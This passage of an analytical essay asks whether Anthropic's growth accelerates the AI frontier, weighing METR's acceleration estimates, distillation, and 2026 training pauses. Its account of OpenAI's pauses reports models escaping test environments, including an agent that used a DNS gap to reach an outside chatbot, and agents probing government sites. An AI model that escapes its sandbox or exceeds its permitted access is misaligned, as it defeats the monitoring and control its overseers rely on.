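The size of the second bias depends on how one measures the lead. If the other large developers shared the loss from Anthropic's chip use, the earlier estimates put their setback at about 8 to 19 days of compute growth. That is much less than Fable 5's lead of at least 84 days, but the high end is close to the three weeks that its margin in points was worth. If OpenAI alone had borne the loss, its setback would have been seven weeks of compute growth, which is more than those three weeks.

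### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's own research may have accelerated more than its public test results show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October reviewing internal test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

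METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says the comparison is with a year earlier. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

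If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before and AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of the increase, it would still be improving them 1.2 times as fast without that help. But METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. At 1.4, the same 80 percent would mean 1.08 times the old pace without AI assistance, which would be hard to tell from no change.

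dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, redrew METR's main graph and found another pattern that fits it well. In that version, Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced its larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump moves later capabilities forward once, by the same amount, while a faster pace moves each one forward by more than the last. At 1.63 times the old pace, a year's work yields about seven and a half months of extra progress, compared with 12 months at double the pace. dprkay agrees that METR's evidence rules out a jump alone.

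Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted non-public information, as it had the right to do. METR could still state its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also warned that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it.

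In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but it thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then.

The assessment also relies on well-specified tasks, a limit that more access would not remove. A computer can check the answers to such tasks, so developers can easily train on them and AI agents can test their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares tests of this kind with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. He extrapolates from METR's tests to an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's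 own central figure for its real work, and 177 times the 9 minutes or so implied by Google's. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data. Without it, nobody can calculate a leave-one-out frontier for real research work.

### Google DeepMind's report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the same month as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

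In an interview published several weeks later, on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. He called its help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process ran without people.

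These statements can both be true if AI help replaced other sources of progress that were running out, leaving the overall rate unchanged, or if the rate began to rise only after the October analysis. The quick run of releases is weak evidence of faster progress, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Google DeepMind and METR also used different tests and methods, so the gap between a doubling at Anthropic and no change at Google DeepMind may be smaller than it seems. The bottom of METR's range, a 10 percent acceleration, could easily be mistaken for a steady trend. If the difference is real, though, it weakens the case that laboratories are interchangeable. Google has more computing power than Anthropic, and its researchers also use AI heavily, so Anthropic would have to be getting more out of both.

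### Whether one laboratory's acceleration moves the frontier

When a trailing lab speeds up, it doesn't advance the frontier until it passes the leader. On Epoch AI's index, most of Claude's recent gain on its rivals was catching up. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.0 in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 held the record at 147.1. By the time Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Claude's best score had risen by 19.5 points, about a third more than the best rival's 14.7. Of the 4.8 points Claude gained on its rivals, 4.0 closed the gap and 0.8 raised the frontier.

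Once a laboratory is in front, improving faster than its rivals should widen its lead. If Anthropic had improved at 28 points a year from June 2026 and its rivals at 14, its lead would have grown by almost six points by the launch of Fable 5.2 in November. Instead, OpenAI was roughly level within days of that launch.

This has several possible explanations. OpenAI may also have accelerated, whether or not Claude contributed. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with OpenAI, so a doubling in that comparison doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic was moving faster than everyone else. Anthropic may also have kept its best models inside the company for some time before release, in which case the frontier could have moved further than the public index shows.

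The clearest acceleration in the public record is associated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI, not Anthropic, released the first of these in September 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested four measures of progress and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, including its own index and METR's time horizons. The pattern that fitted best was a jump followed by growth two to three times as fast, both associated with reasoning models.

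Since then, the index's frontier has risen in a roughly straight line, even though Anthropic's estimated compute grew more than fivefold in 2025 alone. The line should have steepened if that growth had greatly sped up the whole frontier. The growth could still have had an effect, because developers may need more and more resources to keep gaining 14 points a year. In that case, the line might have flattened without Anthropic's chips and competition.

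### Spillover from published work and copied products

Rivals can also advance by using what Anthropic has learned, some of which it chooses to publish. In 2022, it published Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. In 2024, it published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside data and software. OpenAI and Google later adopted the protocol.

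Neither example is strong evidence about the effects of Anthropic's growth. Constitutional AI came out before the company grew large, so it belongs in the comparison with a world where Anthropic was never founded. The protocol is a set of rules for software, which a company with little computing power could also have written. A large user base may have helped make it a standard, but OpenAI could have established a standard of its own. Spillover that depends on growth has to come from things only a large developer can produce, such as frontier models or experiments on them.

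Some of what Anthropic publishes could help slow frontier AI development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company released methods for measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how closely people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its computing power. Anthropic wants other laboratories to use these methods so that a coordinated slowdown would be easier to check.

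Rivals can copy a product's design by using the product, as OpenAI and Google may have done with Claude Code. Copying the design can speed up a rival's next model if its researchers start using coding agents sooner as a result, though it doesn't make the current model more capable. The effect would be largest at a company that had models capable of doing the work and lacked only a convenient tool.

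### Training on Claude's outputs

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a process called distillation. Anthropic's terms restrict the use of Claude's outputs to build competing models, but the company can't release a model to the public and keep its answers secret. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

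People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defend it as a standard technique.

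Even if the official is right, distillation probably has little direct effect on the frontier. Kimi K3, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index as of 1 September 2026, came out more than four months after OpenAI had passed its score. Epoch AI found a longer delay in cybersecurity, where the best freely downloadable model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Distillation would directly bring the frontier forward only if it saved a Chinese developer more time than the developer is behind. That is unlikely, since training on another model's answers mostly helps a developer reach abilities that model already has.

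The accusation also concerns American models in general. Without Claude, Chinese developers could have collected more answers from OpenAI's models. Claude therefore contributed only what they couldn't have learned elsewhere, perhaps in long coding tasks, where Claude was well ahead on METR's tests for a time.

The indirect effect could be larger. Cheap Chinese models that are only a few months behind take sales from American companies and give those companies a reason to improve faster. These models may also lower the revenue that pays for frontier research. Neither effect would show up in a leave-one-out frontier.

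### What Anthropic keeps secret

Anthropic's redactions are also evidence about spillover. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic knows things about AI research that its rivals don't, and that would help them reach some capabilities sooner. Part of its advantage would then come from methods as well as chips, so rivals given only its chips would not have made the same progress.

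The explanation also suits Anthropic commercially, since most companies prefer to keep useful research from competitors. Rivals may have discovered some of the same methods and kept them secret. Anthropic can't easily find out, so it has a reason to redact a method even if every other large laboratory already uses it.

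## What happened when Anthropic held back

If Anthropic's work moves the frontier, progress might slow when the company holds some of that work back, as it has several times since 2022. Each occasion is a rough natural experiment, meaning an event that nobody arranged for research but changes one thing abruptly enough for people to study the effect.

Anthropic's decisions to hold back fall short of the best natural experiments, which have an outside cause and a similar group that the change didn't affect. Anthropic usually chose the timing itself, perhaps because a delay would do it little harm, and it competes with every large developer, so there is no unaffected group. It also held back different things. Delaying a training run can delay the date when a capability first exists. Keeping a finished model from the company's own researchers can slow their work on the next one. Keeping it from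 customers has neither effect directly, although it reduces revenue and gives rivals less to learn from.

### The first Claude model

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude publicly on 14 March 2023, nearly a year after training that first version.

While Anthropic held Claude back, OpenAI finished training GPT-4, around August 2022 by Brockman's account, and released ChatGPT on 30 November. Even if Claude would have been an instant success, Anthropic's restraint can't have delayed popular AI chatbots by more than about nine months.

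Those months could still have mattered. ChatGPT set off Google's code red and a rush of investment. If a public Claude had done the same in the summer of 2022, developers might have ordered chips and trained later models sooner. But Anthropic was little known and had few chips to serve a large audience. Google had also built a chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public, and knowing that such a chatbot was possible hadn't started a rush.

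The episode is decent evidence that somebody else would have released a chatbot anyway, but Anthropic was still small then, so we can't infer much from it about the company's later growth.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which they describe as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis, and offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected customers. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, which set a public record on Epoch AI's capability index.

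Anthropic restricted sales of Mythos Preview but kept using it for research. In March, its research staff were already estimating that the model made them about four times as productive. The restriction could have lengthened Anthropic's lead, since its own researchers had the model's help while most outsiders couldn't use it, copy it or train on its answers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that Chinese companies would gain less from distilling or stealing American models if those models were less capable.

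OpenAI didn't visibly slow down, and it released GPT-5.5 in late April. Restricting access to Mythos also couldn't keep rivals from knowing what it had shown was possible.

Anthropic was short of chips that spring, so it is hard to know how much revenue it lost by restricting the model. A company with idle chips loses sales when it withholds a model, but Anthropic could use its chips to serve customers of its other models, and its revenue kept growing quickly.

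### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two Claude models. Anthropic didn't choose this, so the timing can't reflect its own view of when holding back would do it little harm. In that respect, the order is a better natural experiment than the others.

It is still a poor test of Anthropic's effect on the frontier's pace, because the order restricted sales abroad and left Anthropic free to train models and use them in its own research. Any effect on the frontier could only have come through lost revenue or foreign developers having less access to Claude's answers.

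Rivals may have picked up some of the foreign customers. OpenAI's revenue grew faster in the third quarter than in the second, but its improved products could also explain that, so the totals don't show how much of the increase came from people who had lost access to Claude.

### The measures of November 2026

Anthropic went furthest in November 2026, when it held back training, internal use and sales together. Amodei announced the measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

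Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

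The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Like the restriction on Mythos, this leaves Anthropic free to use the models internally. If the pause lasts, public test results could show no improvement in Claude even while better versions exist inside the company.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to projects such as alignment from pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks). Their old teams do the work that most directly advances the frontier. Earlier in the year, after its models broke out of test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, paused non-essential training and froze the settings of some reinforcement-learning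 environments, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Moving product engineers probably slowed the next model less than moving people who train it.

The last measure is a trial waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

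The effect of such a rule depends on when the waiting period starts, because developers save many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ends. Otherwise, a company could use a nearly finished version in its research and start the waiting period only when training ends.

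Outsiders can't be sure how much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training anyway. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly.

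### Why a delayed training run can catch up

Even a real six-week delay may make the finished model less than six weeks late, because Anthropic's compute has been growing roughly fourfold a year, or about 17 percent every six weeks. Suppose a training run would have taken 90 days with the chips available in November. With 17 percent more chips in January, the same run would take about 77 days, so the model would be finished about 29 days late instead of 42.

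Better methods can also shorten the delay. annawang warns that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", in which researchers keep finding improvements that large training runs haven't used, and the delayed run can then use them all at once. Moving more than 100 people away from this kind of research makes the overhang smaller, because they would have found some of those improvements.

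### The AI Futures Project's estimates

In the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei, Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay to those capabilities.

The model treats AI research as a loop:

1. Researchers, AI coding tools and computing power for experiments together produce better methods.
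2. Better methods let a laboratory get more capability from each unit of training compute, although further improvements become harder to find.
3. The amount of training compute and the quality of the methods determine how capable the newest models are.
4. More capable models write more of the code and choose better experiments, which speeds up the search for better methods.

A pause in pretraining delays the large training run in step 3, but most of the loop continues. Lifland's estimate assumes that research and development continue, so existing models keep helping with experiments and the laboratory keeps improving its methods. By the time the laboratory reaches dangerous capabilities, it has made up nearly all of the lost time.

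The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it throughout the period when AI is rapidly taking over AI research. In Lifland's results, it delays a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research and development, by a median of about two weeks. It delays a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work, by a median of about four weeks.

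In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

| Length of wait | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
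| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days with a 60-day wait |

The delay grows with each milestone because the wait slows every cycle of the loop. Suppose, as a simplification, that the speed of research depends only on the ability of the models that help with it, and that this ability doubles every three months when each new model starts helping immediately. If each model has to wait 14 days, a doubling takes about 3.3 months, or nine days longer. After three doublings, the laboratory is about four weeks behind.

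Research continues during the wait, however. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a critic of Amodei, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins improving itself in earnest. If all work stopped for 14 days each time, the waits would total 84 days, but the modelled delays are less than half as long.

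Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't add that much time, even with a 60-day wait. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland calls 14 days "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique, but wants a longer period.

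All these figures are uncertain. Lifland describes the results for the 60-to-90-day wait as medians of wide distributions, and they depend on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Nobody has observed AI fully automating AI research, so any estimate of the loop's strength is largely a judgement about the future.

### One laboratory or all of them

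The estimates seem to describe a slowdown at the leading American laboratory, with no equally advanced American rival to replace it. Lifland links to an example run of the model for the 60-to-90-day rule, whose settings begin with an American "Leading lab", followed by a Chinese one. This simplification is reasonable for a law that binds every American company, because they would all slow down together.

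Anthropic's measures apply only to Anthropic. If it reaches a milestone *d* days late, and the next laboratory would have reached it *g* days after Anthropic's original date, the frontier is delayed by the smaller of *d* and *g*. The next table applies this to the three estimates, using three days for the pretraining delay and assuming that the next laboratory doesn't change its plans.

| Delay at Anthropic | Frontier delay if the rival is level | If the rival is 2 weeks behind | If the rival is 8 weeks behind |
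|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | None | 3 days | 3 days |
| 2 weeks | None | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 4 weeks | None | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level in late November. If the companies' unreleased models are equally close, Anthropic's measures alone will hardly delay the frontier. If Anthropic's unreleased models are further ahead, the measures could delay it by the full amounts.

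### How six weeks can be very substantial

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland's estimate of two to three days doesn't contradict this, because Amodei was comparing the delay with the gaps between companies, while Lifland was estimating how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive.

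Claude's longest lead on Epoch AI's index since 2024 lasted between 12 and 23 weeks, so a six-week delay would have used up between a quarter and a half of it. Anthropic sells its models partly on being the best, so losing that much of a lead can cost it a lot of revenue.

When dangerous capabilities will arrive is a separate question. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down, which was about 14 months away when Amodei announced the delay. Six weeks is about a tenth of that time, and two to three days is about half a percent.

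The delay can also be weeks for one capability and days for another. If Anthropic's next model comes out a month late, the capabilities it would have introduced also arrive a month late, unless a rival develops them first. A more distant milestone is delayed less because the company catches up before then.

When competition is close, delaying alone can put Anthropic behind its rivals while slowing the frontier only slightly. If a rival is two weeks behind, a six-week delay puts Anthropic four weeks behind that rival but sets the frontier back only two weeks.

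Investors didn't seem to expect the delay to hurt Anthropic much. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh relays, and they ended the day even higher. Other news may have moved the price, and some investors may have thought that visible caution would help the company with regulators.

In a rare admission, Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic can pull others towards safer practices more strongly when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field." As chief executive of a company that wants to be seen as careful, he has little reason to exaggerate this. He didn't say how large the effect was, and being ahead isn't the same as being big. But if he is right, replaceability doesn't hold completely.

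Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to lead induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He points out that Amodei also thinks a company that is behind can still influence safety, though less strongly, so Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all of its influence.

### How rivals responded in November

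If Anthropic's lead makes rivals hurry, they might slow down when it holds back. OpenAI published a statement by Altman and Brockman on the same day as Amodei's essay. The two men proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

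OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a minimum perplexity and commit not to go below it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls as pretraining improves. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but prefer other methods, partly because a developer could manipulate the measurement. Pachocki himself listed problems, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the progress that comes from outside pretraining.

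A common limit would remove the main weakness of Anthropic's delay, because no participating company could take the lead while another waited. But a proposal for such a limit isn't evidence that OpenAI slowed down because Anthropic did.

Google had been releasing Gemini 4 models in quick succession before Amodei's announcement, so those releases show only how fast it was already moving. No matching delay at Google or a Chinese developer had become public by early December, but a few days is too short for a rival to change a training plan, and a company might keep such a change secret.

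The companies had also begun talking about a slowdown months earlier. In the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing AI development, and in September Altman publicly supported Amodei's call. If OpenAI does slow down in 2027, public pressure and its own accidents may explain it just as well as Anthropic's example does.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own frontier work twice in the months before Anthropic's delay. These pauses show what happens when another laboratory of similar standing holds back.

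| Developer and date | What stopped | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | An unreleased model escaped its test environment |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model got around limits on internet access |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Start of the next model's pretraining | At least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

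*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety in August. Axios reported at the time that the pause covered only some reinforcement learning.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent in a closed test environment found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot outside. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and all use of the newest models with access to tools, but ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. It also decided to replace the affected training run with a new one that had more safeguards, so it lost some finished work as well as 11 days.

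KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI then delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. The company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

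Competitors kept releasing models, but less than seven weeks after ending its September pause, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly matched Anthropic's best model. The pauses may have kept OpenAI from leading for a time, but they didn't leave it visibly behind.

OpenAI's two pauses, which total 25 days, also make Anthropic's later six-week delay look smaller. If each pause had delayed OpenAI's next model by the pause's full length, Anthropic would have lost only 17 days relative to where the two companies stood in the summer. This is a rough comparison, because OpenAI stopped different kinds of work and Anthropic had paused some training of its own. But by November, Anthropic could slow down with less fear that OpenAI would get far ahead.

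The cause of OpenAI's pauses is clearer than that of Anthropic's delay, because an accident prompted them and OpenAI probably wouldn't have chosen those dates. But OpenAI also had to repair its safeguards afterwards, so nobody can separate the effect of stopping from the effect of working under stricter rules.

### From a short pause to years of growth

A six-week delay probably wouldn't be detectable in public test results, even if it slowed the whole frontier. At the recent pace, Epoch AI's index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, well within the measurement error of about three points in each direction. An 11-day pause would amount to less than half a point.

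The effect of a longer delay would be easier to see, but one can't predict it by multiplying the effect of a short one. If each six weeks of delay held back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, a two-year stop in pretraining would hold them back by only about six weeks. That is implausible, because a lab can rely on its existing models and ideas for a while, but after two years it would badly need a new model, and rivals would have had time to hire its staff and take its customers.

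During a pause of a few weeks, Anthropic keeps its chips, contracts, investors and most of its customers, so rivals don't get the resources they might have had if it had stayed small. Suppliers that plan data centres two or three years ahead don't cancel them just because one training run starts in January instead of November. The machines built to meet Anthropic's demand remain, and so do the coding products that rivals developed after Claude Code.

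In the formula for Anthropic's effect, a short pause reduces Anthropic's lead and leaves displacement almost unchanged. It may slightly reduce induced response and spillover, but those take months to appear. So even if a pause were measured perfectly, we could learn little from it about when OpenAI or Google would have reached today's capabilities if Anthropic had never signed its large compute contracts.
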